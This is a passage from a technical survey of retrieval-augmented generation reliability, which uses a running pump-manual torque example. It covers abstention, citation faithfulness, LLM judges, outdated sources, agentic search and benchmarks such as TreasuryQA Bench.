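The simplest remedy is to tell the model to abstain when the context doesn't contain the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, pairing each question with different sets of five passages. In one set, no passage contained the answer. In another, Setiawan had altered one passage to support a false answer, for example by replacing the name of a song's singer with another person's name.

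With the instruction, the models answered at most 3 percent of questions when the evidence was missing. When one passage was misleading, they answered 41.6 percent, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason step by step about the evidence before deciding made little difference.

We would expect this from the definition of sufficient context. The instruction is to check whether the passages contain an answer, and the misleading passage does. An instruction to abstain should therefore help when the torque table is missing from the index, but not when the index holds only the 2019 edition.

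Setiawan also had the models answer without documents, then abstain if that answer was reasonably confident and conflicted with the one from the context. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3 percent, but it also discarded many correct answers. The check would work especially badly for the pump manual, because if the model had learned 45 N·m from the 2019 edition during training, the check would reject the correct figure from the new manual and accept the wrong one from the old.

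Thakur and colleagues found that a strict prompt telling models to use only the supplied context also made them decline many questions that the collection could answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports large differences between models in how often they abstain despite having enough information. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, did so 12 percent of the time, and smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to do so more often.

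### Training models to abstain

Training can change how often a model abstains more than a prompt does, but it often doesn't improve the model's judgement about when to abstain. Thakur and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after abstention training. Correct abstention rose from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but the trained model attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions. In this model and two similar ones, a given increase in caution reduced the share of answerable questions attempted by about as much as it did in models without this training.

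Joren and colleagues replaced some training answers with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, looks more encouraging. In Muhamed and colleagues' comparison, it raised the rate of correct refusals at every model size, in one case by a factor of 3.4. But the starting rate was very low, and the largest model in that family still refused correctly only 19.3 percent of the time.

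Another approach is to train a model to state how likely its answer is to be correct, instead of training it to decide whether to answer. Liu and colleagues trained a model on about 2,000 examples that judged whether each passage was useful and whether the passages contradicted one another, then gave an answer and a probability. They report that calibration error fell by 10.9 percent on the type of question used in training and by 8.0 percent on others. A developer could then choose the minimum probability for answering in each use, which isn't possible with a model trained only to refuse.

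### Combining confidence and sufficiency

Joren and colleagues kept the decision to abstain separate from the model that writes the answer, and based it on two signals. The first was the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. For open models, they obtained this by sampling 20 answers and prompting the model several times to judge whether each was right. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they requested the two most likely answers with a probability for each. The second signal was a yes-or-no label from a smaller model that rated whether the context was sufficient.

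They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the risk of a wrong answer from the confidence score and the context label. The system abstained when that risk exceeded a threshold. A high confidence score can outweigh a label of insufficient context, so the system can still answer some of those questions.

On one question set, combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by more than 5 percent compared with using confidence alone, when the system answered about 70 percent of the questions. Gemma 27B gained more than 10 percent when the system answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On a harder set, where Gemma was right only 18.4 percent of the time, the sufficiency label added nothing.

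A developer can add this method to a commercial model without retraining and adjust the threshold later. Setting the threshold requires questions with known answers from the same technical collection, since a threshold that gives 95 percent accuracy on trivia may give much less on torque values. Like the instruction to abstain, the method doesn't catch outdated tables, because they still count as sufficient. The pump maker could add the edition date as a third signal.

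## Checking answers against their sources

A developer can use a confidence threshold to decide whether to release an answer, but this doesn't check what the answer states. The developer can also compare each statement in the finished answer with the retrieved text.

### Scoring claims and citations

A program, usually a language model, first splits the answer into claims, which are minimal factual statements that make sense on their own. For each claim, a checker then decides whether the retrieved text supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The faithfulness score is the share of claims that the text supports:

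$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

If the answer has citations, the developer can calculate two more scores. Citation recall is the share of claims supported by the passages they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them.

Suppose the search returns three chunks from the 2024 pump manual: the torque table (A), the order of tightening (B) and the inspection instructions (C). The model's answer contains four claims.

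| Claim | Cited chunk | Do the retrieved chunks support it? | Does the cited chunk support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the casing bolts to 60 N·m | A | Yes | Yes |
| Tighten opposite bolts in turn | B | Yes | Yes |
| Replace any bolt with damaged threads | B | Yes, in C | No |
| The bolts are stainless steel | None | No | No |

Faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. Citation recall is 2/4, or 0.50, and citation precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The claim about stainless steel lowers the faithfulness score even if it is true.

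Suppose chunk A is an outdated torque table from 2019. The answer makes only two claims: tighten the casing bolts to 45 N·m, citing A, and tighten opposite bolts in turn, citing B. All three scores are 1.0, but the technician applies 25 percent too little torque. The scores don't use anything outside the retrieved text, so they can't show that a page is out of date.

Faithfulness and agreement with a reference answer can differ widely in practice. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, tested GPT-5 with lexical retrieval on questions about the GDPR. The retrieved text supported 90.9 percent of the model's claims, but the reference answers supported only 49.6 percent. Part of this gap is harmless, since an answer can include correct details that the reference leaves out.

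A cited passage may also support a claim only in part. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) describes claims that stay on the passage's topic but go beyond what it says in certainty, scope, date or numerical detail. If the old table is headed "values as of March 2019" and the answer is "the torque is 45 N·m", the answer omits the date and so implies that the value still holds. A checker that compares dates could flag this, but one that only looks for the figure would not.

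### Citing a passage the model did not use

A cited passage can support a claim even if the model took the claim from somewhere else. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that passage. This differs from the faithfulness score, which compares the answer with the text regardless of how the model arrived at the answer. In their experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful by this definition. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which the model produces a statement from memory and then cites a passage that fits.

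The reader may not notice a problem, because the cited page confirms the answer. But if a later edition raised the torque to 65 N·m, a model that had memorized 60 could keep giving 60 and cite the new table for it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models answer from memory in this way. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model using the passages would give the false value, while one using its memory would repeat the original. The share of claims from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 13.3 percent for the one with 14 billion. It was 15.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory still had a citation.

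These rates depended on how implausible the false date was. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.5 percent when the date was two to five years off and 17.6 percent when it was more than a century off. More usefully, in about a quarter of cases this model gave the false value, added the one learned in training and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

The altered passages no longer contained the original value, so an ordinary support check should have caught the claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared each claim with the passage it cited, using an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, the entailment model rated the claim from memory as less well supported only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The same kind of check could miss wrong values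 in technical documents, such as torque settings, as well as wrong dates.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how models with 7 billion parameters choose what to cite. They copied four words of an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited, then repeated the question. One model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Before any special training, a model switched its citation this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages.

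Developers had trained three versions of the model to search and answer correctly, but those versions did no better overall. The test suggests that these models choose citations partly by matching words. It doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since the model may have taken the actor's name from the article it first cited.

### Error rates of LLM judges and trained detectors

Toolkits such as RAGAS use an LLM judge to check the claims. A trained detector is usually a smaller model that has learned from answers labelled as supported or unsupported. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with trained detectors on TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers based on encyclopedia articles, web pages and medical documents. People had marked 35 percent of the answers as hallucinated, meaning that at least one sentence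 contradicted the supplied text or had no basis in it.

For a checker, precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In the next table, short contexts have fewer than 1,000 characters and long ones more than 5,000.

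| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1, short contexts | F1, long contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.601 | 0.821 | 0.712 | 0.621 |
| Trained detector (Mistral 7B) | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.725 | 0.504 |

At these rates, if 350 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the LLM judge would catch about 287 of them, miss 63 and wrongly flag about 190 good answers. The long-context scores are closer to ordinary use, because ten chunks of several hundred words each contain far more than 5,000 characters. Both models are now old, and a current judge would probably do better.

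A trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a test set whose errors came from a language model told to make them. Deliberate errors seem to be much easier to detect than accidental ones, so a developer who tests a checker only on deliberate errors will probably overrate it.

The human labels are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues found that a single annotator was right only about 77 percent of the time, so they collected several labels per sentence. In *RT4CHART*, Yu and Zhang (2026) relabelled another widely used test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucinations as the original labels recorded. Their checker, which tests each claim separately, had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718 on 408 answers, so it missed more than a quarter of the hallucinated ones.

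Das and colleagues had a legal expert label 838 claims from answers about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code, then ran an automatic checker on the same claims. For claims that the law supported, the checker's F1 was 0.79 on the GDPR and 0.86 on the civil code. But it found only 9 of the 31 claims that contradicted the law, and it wrongly labelled more than 60 others as contradictions. The checker used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and 31 cases are too few to estimate precisely how often it finds contradictions.

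As with LLM relevance labels, specialists should therefore grade a sample of answers before a company relies on an automatic score, especially since the Wyoming study's judge and human rater agreed poorly on individual answers.

### Exact quotations and the SEC-filings study

In an exact-quote check, the answering model has to copy the passage that contains its answer, and an ordinary program, rather than a language model, checks whether that passage appears on the cited page. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) measured how many wrong answers pass such a check, using reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

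The test has 1,000 questions about 90 annual and quarterly reports from 45 large companies. Its correct answers come from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their figures. Each question comes with three pages, so the test involves no search. For 875 questions, the pages are the one with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random one. For the other 125, none of the pages contains the figure, and the correct response is "not found".

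Ten open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters had to give the value, its scale (such as millions), the page and an exact quotation. The checker accepted an answer if the format was valid, the page was one of the three, and the quotation appeared word for word on that page and contained the value. It did not compare answers with the correct ones.

The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave a correct answer with valid evidence to 82.7 percent of the answerable questions, and the weakest did so for 17.1 percent. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed every check. Nandula calls these "confident-wrong" answers, although the models gave no confidence scores.

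| Error | Share of the 944 answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale or unit | 57% |
| Another period or column of the right line | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

A model that picks the wrong scale or column can still quote the right line, which will contain the digits it reports. Asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 30, 2025, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct row of four figures but reported −2,874 million dollars instead of the next figure, 3,145 million. In the pump manual, the row "Casing bolts M12 60" would pass as evidence for 60 foot-pounds as easily as for 60 N·m, and a row from the 2019 table would pass as evidence for 45.

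For the "not found" questions, the models also invented 73 figures that passed every check. With these included, about 16 percent of all answers that passed were wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B alone, the share was about 5 percent.

Nandula then tried two remedies. One was to give the model the name of the failed check and let it answer again. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of confident-wrong answers did not fall for any model and rose significantly for four. A model can pass on the second attempt by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong value.

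Having models write out their reasoning before answering worked better, reducing confident-wrong answers in all five ranked models that offer this option. For gpt-oss-20b, they fell from 112 to 56. However, the models generated 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B's confident-wrong answers fell from 36 to 16, but its accuracy also fell, to 74.6 percent, because it often reached the length limit before finishing.

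A stricter checker could address the two largest groups of errors by requiring the model to also quote the column heading and the statement of units, then verifying that they belong to the figure. The exact percentages are less certain than the problem itself, because an AI assistant reviewed the quality-control samples and Nandula did not verify them all. Larger models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a system that also has to find the pages would add search errors.

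### Recognising an outdated document

A checker needs evidence that a newer edition exists to reject a genuine quotation from a superseded manual. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how well LLM judges use such evidence. Their main test used 48 internet technical standards that later standards had replaced. Each judge received a dated question, an answer citing the old standard, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, with any sentence stating the replacement removed from the abstracts. A judge was counted as catching the error only if it gave the replacement as its reason.

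To measure false alarms, the researchers added 48 correct answers that cited an older standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. They also repeated the test with a line from the publisher's record stating whether the cited standard was still in force. All figures in the table are out of 48.

| Judge | Caught, both texts | False alarms, both texts | Caught, status line added | False alarms, status line added |
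|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 8 | 48 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 6 | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 9 | 48 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 6 | 47 | 0 |

Without the status line, the judges seem to have relied partly on how similar the two standards looked. Every false alarm involved a pair with almost identical titles, and Gemma caught only 2 of the 15 replacements that had a clearly different title.

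With a correct record, a simple lookup would catch all 48 errors without a language model. But real records have gaps, so the researchers deleted half of the replacements from the record. The status line for those 24 old standards then read "in force", and the judges often accepted it despite having both texts. Gemini caught 23 of the 24 errors from the texts alone but only 1 with the incomplete record. The number caught fell from 23 to 9 for GPT-5.5, from 17 to 9 for Claude and from 13 to 0 for Gemma. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for every judge except Gemma, but also brought back false alarms.

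In a separate case study on Indian rooftop-solar rules, two models shown both versions of a clause still missed most answers that cited the replaced one. Qwen2.5 14B caught 13 of 42 such answers, and Gemma 4 26B caught 9. With a status line, they caught 32 and 25, gains of 45 and 40 percentage points when averaged over the clauses. But they also flagged 10 and 20 of the 42 answers that the key marked as correct.

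Shah and colleagues treat this case study as descriptive only, because its answer key failed their quality checks. Human reviewers agreed with only 23 of the 40 supposedly correct answers they checked, so the models may have been right to flag some of them. Nearly all of Gemma's objections to the "correct" answers were also about something other than whether the clause was in force.

For the pump maker, the safest approach is probably to keep a list of superseded editions and have an ordinary program reject any citation to them. An LLM judge could then look for replacements missing from the list. It should compare the documents without seeing the list, because an incomplete list can lead it to miss the omissions it is meant to find. A person would have to review its false alarms.

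### Assigning an error to a stage

When a check reveals a wrong answer, the developer still has to find out which part of the system caused it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe 16 types of error across four stages: chunking, retrieval, reranking and generation. An LLM judge compares each answer with a reference answer to identify the wrong ones. A program then assigns each error to a stage, working backwards from the end:

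1. If the language model received enough of the relevant chunks, the program assigns the error to generation.
2. If it did not, but the search had found more of them before reranking, the program assigns the error to reranking.
3. Otherwise, a language model lists the key concepts in the question and looks for them in the relevant chunks. If any are missing, the program assigns the error to chunking.
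4. If all of them are there, the program assigns the error to retrieval.

Leung and colleagues applied this method to 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, 832 of which their system answered wrongly. The most common chunking error separated a statement from the words that identify its subject. One chunk about typhoons referred only to "the country", so the search missed it when the question was about the Philippines. The researchers therefore began splitting the text at sentence boundaries and sent more chunks to the model.

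| Stage | Errors before the changes | Errors after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

The changes removed more than a third of the errors, all from the stages before generation. Generation errors rose slightly, perhaps because some questions that had failed at the search stage now reached the model and failed there. Few of the original errors were fabrications. The program classified 34 that way and 178 as misinterpretations of the retrieved text.

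These counts are only a rough guide. When the researchers examined 377 errors by hand, their labels matched the program's on the stage in 57.8 percent of cases and on the exact type in about 40 percent. The program assigned too many errors to generation, including 40 of the 161 that the researchers assigned to retrieval. This may be because a context can contain enough relevant chunks to pass the first test but lack the one the answer depends on.

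The method also doesn't cover faults in the documents, and it starts after the parser has extracted the text. Unless the pump maker checks the extracted text first, the program could report a splitting or search error when the OCR program failed to read a table.

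## Systems that search repeatedly or read whole documents

A system that searches once has to answer from the results of that search. Two other designs avoid this limit. In agentic retrieval, the model, usually called an agent, reads the results and can search again. In long-context reading, the system puts whole documents into the prompt instead of selected chunks.

### One question, several searches

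Take the question about casing-bolt torque with oiled threads again. Suppose the 2024 manual calls the bolts "housing screws" and puts the rule on oiled threads in a different chapter from the torque table. An agent could reach the right answer, 48 N·m, in three searches:

1. It searches for "casing bolt torque oiled threads". The results include the 2019 torque table and a 2024 parts list with the entry "housing screws (formerly casing bolts)".
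2. It searches for "housing screw torque 2024" and finds the new table, which gives 60 N·m and has a footnote about lubricated threads.
3. It searches for "lubricated threads", finds the 20 percent reduction and calculates 48 N·m.

A single search would probably miss part of this, because the best words for the second and third queries appear only in earlier results.

The same dependence can lead the agent to a wrong answer. If the first search misses the parts list, the agent has only the 2019 table to build on. It may then search for "2019 service manual oiled threads", find the same 20 percent rule in the old manual and answer 36 N·m. The second search makes this answer look better supported, although both pages come from the superseded edition. The agent could also stop after finding 60 N·m and never see the rule on oiled threads.

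Real agents build queries from earlier results. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 14 million search requests and found that many of the new words in agents' queries also appeared in text they had already retrieved. Later searches also tend to return documents that earlier searches had found. In 26,482 recorded runs of one agent, *ITER* (2026) found that, on average, 7.6 of the ten results were new in the second search, but only 3.9 were new from the eighth search onward.

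An agent may stop searching because it chooses to answer, reaches a search limit or triggers a safeguard against repeated queries. Stopping therefore need not reflect calibrated confidence, as *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) points out.

### What the extra searches gain and cost

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) compared single and agentic search on business and government documents, using the same embedding model for both. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, raised nDCG at 10 from 64.4 to 69.2 on a 100-point scale by rephrasing failed queries, splitting complicated questions and using what it had just read. But it took 136 seconds and about 759,000 input tokens per question, while a single search took 0.67 seconds.

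A better embedding model can be a cheaper way to improve results than an agent. In the same test, a smaller embedding model scored 55.8 alone and 62.4 with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, while the larger embedding model scored 64.4 in a single search. The agent helped more on questions that share little wording with the relevant documents, such as a maths problem that calls for a particular theorem. An agent running on Opus 4.5 raised the score on a test of such questions from 38.3 to 50.8.

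In *AgenticRAG*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools to search a collection, find words within a document and open it at a chosen line. On 150 questions about company filings, their system answered 92 percent correctly with GPT-5-mini, close to the 94 percent the same model achieved when given the right pages directly. The system used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, compared with 14,700 for a single search.

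The paper also reports 24.24 percent for traditional RAG. No whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives that percentage, so the baseline may come from a different sample, and the size of the improvement is uncertain. The system was weak on questions that needed many documents because it was designed to read a few closely.

The advantage of agents is less clear when they are compared with a well-built single-search system. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found neither design better overall, while the agent cost up to 3.6 times as much. The agent was better at rewriting queries, but a reranker was better at choosing among the retrieved documents. Suresh and colleagues send simple questions to ordinary RAG and complicated ones to an agent. An agent's answers need separate checks even when it retrieves better passages, because multi-step answering in the Wyoming study raised precision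 but sharply lowered faithfulness.

### Reading whole documents

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared RAG with long-context reading on 162 questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, answered every question with both methods, giving 324 pairs of answers. For long-context reading, the prompt always contained all three machines' manuals.

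| Measure | RAG with dense retrieval | Whole manuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 73.1% |
| Average input tokens | 8,399 | 247,754 |
| Average cost per question | $0.0045 | $0.118 |
| Average response time | 5.4 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. At these prices, each additional correct answer cost about $1.47, which may be worth paying for a safety question but not for routine ones.

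Long-context reading of whole manuals gave the right answer in 52 cases where RAG was wrong, but the wrong answer in 27 where RAG was right. A system that always picked the better of the two answers would have been right 81.5 percent of the time. An LLM judge graded the answers, and it sometimes marked a justified refusal as wrong because the reference answer relied on information outside the manuals.

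This approach works only if the documents fit in the prompt. The 84 company filings in Suresh and colleagues' test contain 9.8 million tokens, over nine times the limit of GPT-5.5. Even when both pump manuals fit, the model has to identify which edition applies.

*SagaScale* (2026) compared all three approaches on full-length novels. Agentic retrieval beat a single search for nearly every model. Supplying the whole book could easily beat both if the model could handle that much text. Accuracy fell with book length under every method, but agentic retrieval had the smallest proportional drop. Novels contain few of the near-identical records that make technical collections difficult, so the ranking may not hold for technical documents.

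A system can also search first and then read whole documents selectively. de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, describe one for the regulatory filings of Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. The agent retrieves about five chunks at a time and can limit each search to a particular exhibit or year. If the chunks point strongly to one document, a second model reads all of it and returns a summary or selected passages. The rule for doing this is

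$$\Delta U>\lambda_T\,\Delta T+\lambda_C\,\Delta C$$

where $\Delta U$ is the expected gain in evidence, $\Delta T$ the added time and $\Delta C$ the added cost. The two $\lambda$ values set how much time and cost matter. Complex research tasks typically take 10 to 20 minutes. Returning only a summary keeps the main agent's context short, but the main agent can't notice a number that the second model miscopied unless it checks the page.

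### TreasuryQA Bench: finding and reading scanned records

*TreasuryQA Bench* tests the whole process, from finding a file to reporting an exact figure. Its collection has 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications, totaling 118,524 pages, with no machine-readable text. Agents search by file name in a simulated Dropbox folder, then send chosen pages to an OCR service. Each of the 70 tasks has one numerical answer, and a program accepts only values within a narrow range around it.

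The test's builders also listed 303 known wrong answers, such as those that come from a misread digit, a neighbouring row, the wrong year or a reversed sign, and made sure the accepted ranges excluded them. Ten agents attempted each task three times in October 2026.

| Agent's model | Solved, all scans | Clear scans | Very blurry scans | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 62% | 60% | $1.56 |
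| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.0% | 55% | 50% | $2.45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.4% | 73% | 25% | $0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.0% | 55% | 37% | $1.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9% | 54% | 12% | $1.19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.1% | 40% | 20% | $0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.6% | 40% | 5% | $2.55 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 27.1% | 37% | 7% | $0.24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.1% | 21% | 3% | $3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7% | 24% | 3% | $1.17 |

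Opus's lead over Argon isn't statistically significant. Argon was right more often when it gave a number (83 versus 69 percent), but it ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts. Spending more did not improve accuracy. Each solved attempt cost about $0.70 with DeepSeek, $2.40 with Opus and nearly $20 with Grok.

The next table groups the tasks by what the question asks for.

| Type of task | Tasks | Very blurry | Solved, all agents |
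|---|---|---|---|
| Read one printed figure | 7 | 43% | 37.1% |
| Add up lines of one table | 10 | 40% | 36.3% |
| Difference between two items in one year | 12 | 42% | 25.6% |
| Change between two periods | 12 | 33% | 40.3% |
| Share of a total | 13 | 23% | 44.1% |
| Percentage change or excess | 5 | 20% | 63.3% |
| Statistic or selection over many years | 11 | 0% | 42.4% |

Reading a single figure was harder than calculating a percentage change, partly because more of the scans for single-figure tasks were very blurry. Rounding may also help with percentages, since misreading a final digit can make an exact dollar amount wrong but barely changes a ratio. With only 5 to 13 tasks per type, these differences are rough.

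Agents usually located a volume by its name within a minute, so finding the file was rarely the main difficulty. Misread digits were the most common cause of failure, at 36 percent. In the task on state unemployment accounts, for example, agents read a faint 8 as a 6 in 16 of the 30 attempts. The table's totals could have settled the digit, but agents tended to trust the printed or extracted figure. In 30 failed replies across the test, the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check had pointed to the right answer.

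Agents gave only 20 of the 303 answers on the list of known wrong answers. Of the 38 wrong numbers that four or more agents shared, 29 weren't on the list. A pump maker's test for foreseeable mistakes, such as 45 N·m, may therefore miss the common ones. Agreement between agents is also weak protection. The most common answer was wrong on 20 of the 70 tasks, so a majority vote could solve at most 50, although agents solved 68 in at least one attempt each.

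The scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary office questions, because the test's builders chose figures that a table's totals could confirm, which favoured faint and hard-to-read ones. The builders work for Veris AI, which makes the simulated Dropbox. They released the test with Reducto, which supplied the OCR service. Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer, also did much of the checking of the answer key.

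### Enlarging the collection

In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope as a document collection grows. They took 100 difficult questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, and enlarged the collection to 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 documents without changing the questions or their evidence. All the agents used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

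Their own design, IndexAct, stayed between 70 and 74 percent accurate, and its cost changed little. DCI-Agent-Lite, which scans the raw files with text-search commands, became less accurate and more expensive. A third agent, which used ordinary lexical retrieval, also had steady costs but was less accurate than IndexAct at every size. An index therefore seems to explain the steady cost, but not IndexAct's higher accuracy.

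IndexAct lets the agent narrow a set of documents before reading any of them. In the pump collection, a filter for "torque" might leave 900 documents, and adding the pump's model number might leave six. The agent sees these counts, can return to an earlier set, and requests text only when it needs it. When Kim and colleagues replaced the counts with a signal showing only whether a set was empty, accuracy on the 100 questions fell from 74 to 62 percent. When they had text previews added automatically, the agent took fewer steps and found less evidence. Accuracy was then 70 percent, but the difference from 74 percent is small enough to be chance.

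The added documents were general web pages, mostly unrelated to the questions, whereas those in the Wyoming growth experiment came from the same agency as the correct documents. Forty manuals for similar pumps could therefore cause more problems than 700,000 web pages.

### Measuring a search that the model directs

Precision at k describes one ranked list, but an agent produces several, and each depends on what the agent has already read. One alternative is cumulative recall, the share of needed documents found by all searches so far. Like the coverage score for facts, it counts each document only once. If only the new torque table and the rule on oiled threads count as needed, cumulative recall in the pump example is 0 after the first search, 0.5 after the second and 1 after the third.

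The first search scores zero, even though it returned the parts list containing the term "housing screws", and the second search might have failed without that term. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) reports that a passage's usefulness in a single search does not predict its effect in a multi-step search. A developer can measure that effect by removing the passage and letting the agent continue from that point.

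*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using the same search program. Accuracy correlated strongly with cumulative recall after 25 searches (0.99) but only weakly with the amount of text in the context (0.16). The best agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1 percent of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the weakest, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0 percent correctly with a median of 33. Six agents are few for a correlation, but the pattern also held within single questions, where agents that missed the evidence almost never answered correctly.

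This link is much closer than the one in Samuel and colleagues' iterative system, probably in part because cumulative recall counts everything the agent found, including after it changed its queries. Cumulative recall therefore measures the agent and the search program together. A developer who wants to compare search programs has to keep the agent the same, and one who wants to compare agents has to keep the search program and collection the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that a fixed collection like BrowseComp-Plus allows both comparisons, but that most evaluations still score only the final answer.

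Systems with similar final scores can also fail for different reasons. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 69.2 and 68.6 percent. Slightly more than half of Kimi's errors came after it had retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question, so it would benefit from better checking. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from never finding such a document, so better queries would help it more than they would help Kimi.

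An agent can take a different path on each run, so one attempt per question isn't enough to measure its reliability. In TreasuryQA Bench, Opus solved 81.4 percent of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 45.7 percent in all three.

### Repairing a failed search

Restarting an agent after it fails discards its correct steps and may repeat the mistake. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find the earliest error in a failed run. Their system keeps everything before that point and chooses a repair to suit the error.

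| Error | Repair | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer | 39.5% |
| Wrong reasoning from sufficient evidence | Reason again from the same evidence | 24.1% |
| Good query, but the search missed the evidence | Reword the query and retrieve more | 17.1% |
| Misdirected query | Make a new plan and search again | 13.1% |

The query "casing bolt torque 2024" seeks the right information, even if its wording makes the search miss the new table. The query "2019 service manual oiled threads" is misdirected, and rewording it would only find more of the old manual. The diagnosis model was worst at recognising misdirected queries, where its labels matched a larger model's 62 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for all errors.

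Overall, the system repaired 20.1 percent of failures. With one common agent design, it repaired 21.8 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for starting again. These results come from testing models with 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. The researchers used reference answers to select the failed runs. A live system has no reference answers, so something else has to trigger the repair. For the pump maker, the trigger could be the list of superseded editions. If the answer cites the 2019 manual, the program could return the agent to the step before that manual entered the context and exclude the manual from the next search.

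## Error rates found in law, medicine, finance and engineering

Most of the tests described so far isolated one part of a system. Other studies have tested whole systems on questions from a single profession and found errors in anywhere from under 10 percent to more than half of answers. These figures can't be used to rank professions or products, because each study had its own questions, graders and definition of an error.

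Even the length of the answers can change the result. If an answer contains $m$ claims, and each has the same independent chance $h$ of being wrong, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-h)^m$$

With $h$ at 1.5 percent, an answer with five claims has a 7 percent chance of containing an error, and an answer with 18 claims has a 24 percent chance. A study that counts answers with any error therefore makes a wordy system look worse than a brief one, even if their individual claims are equally reliable.

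### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research. To check the vendors' advertising, the researchers registered their questions and method before collecting the answers. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

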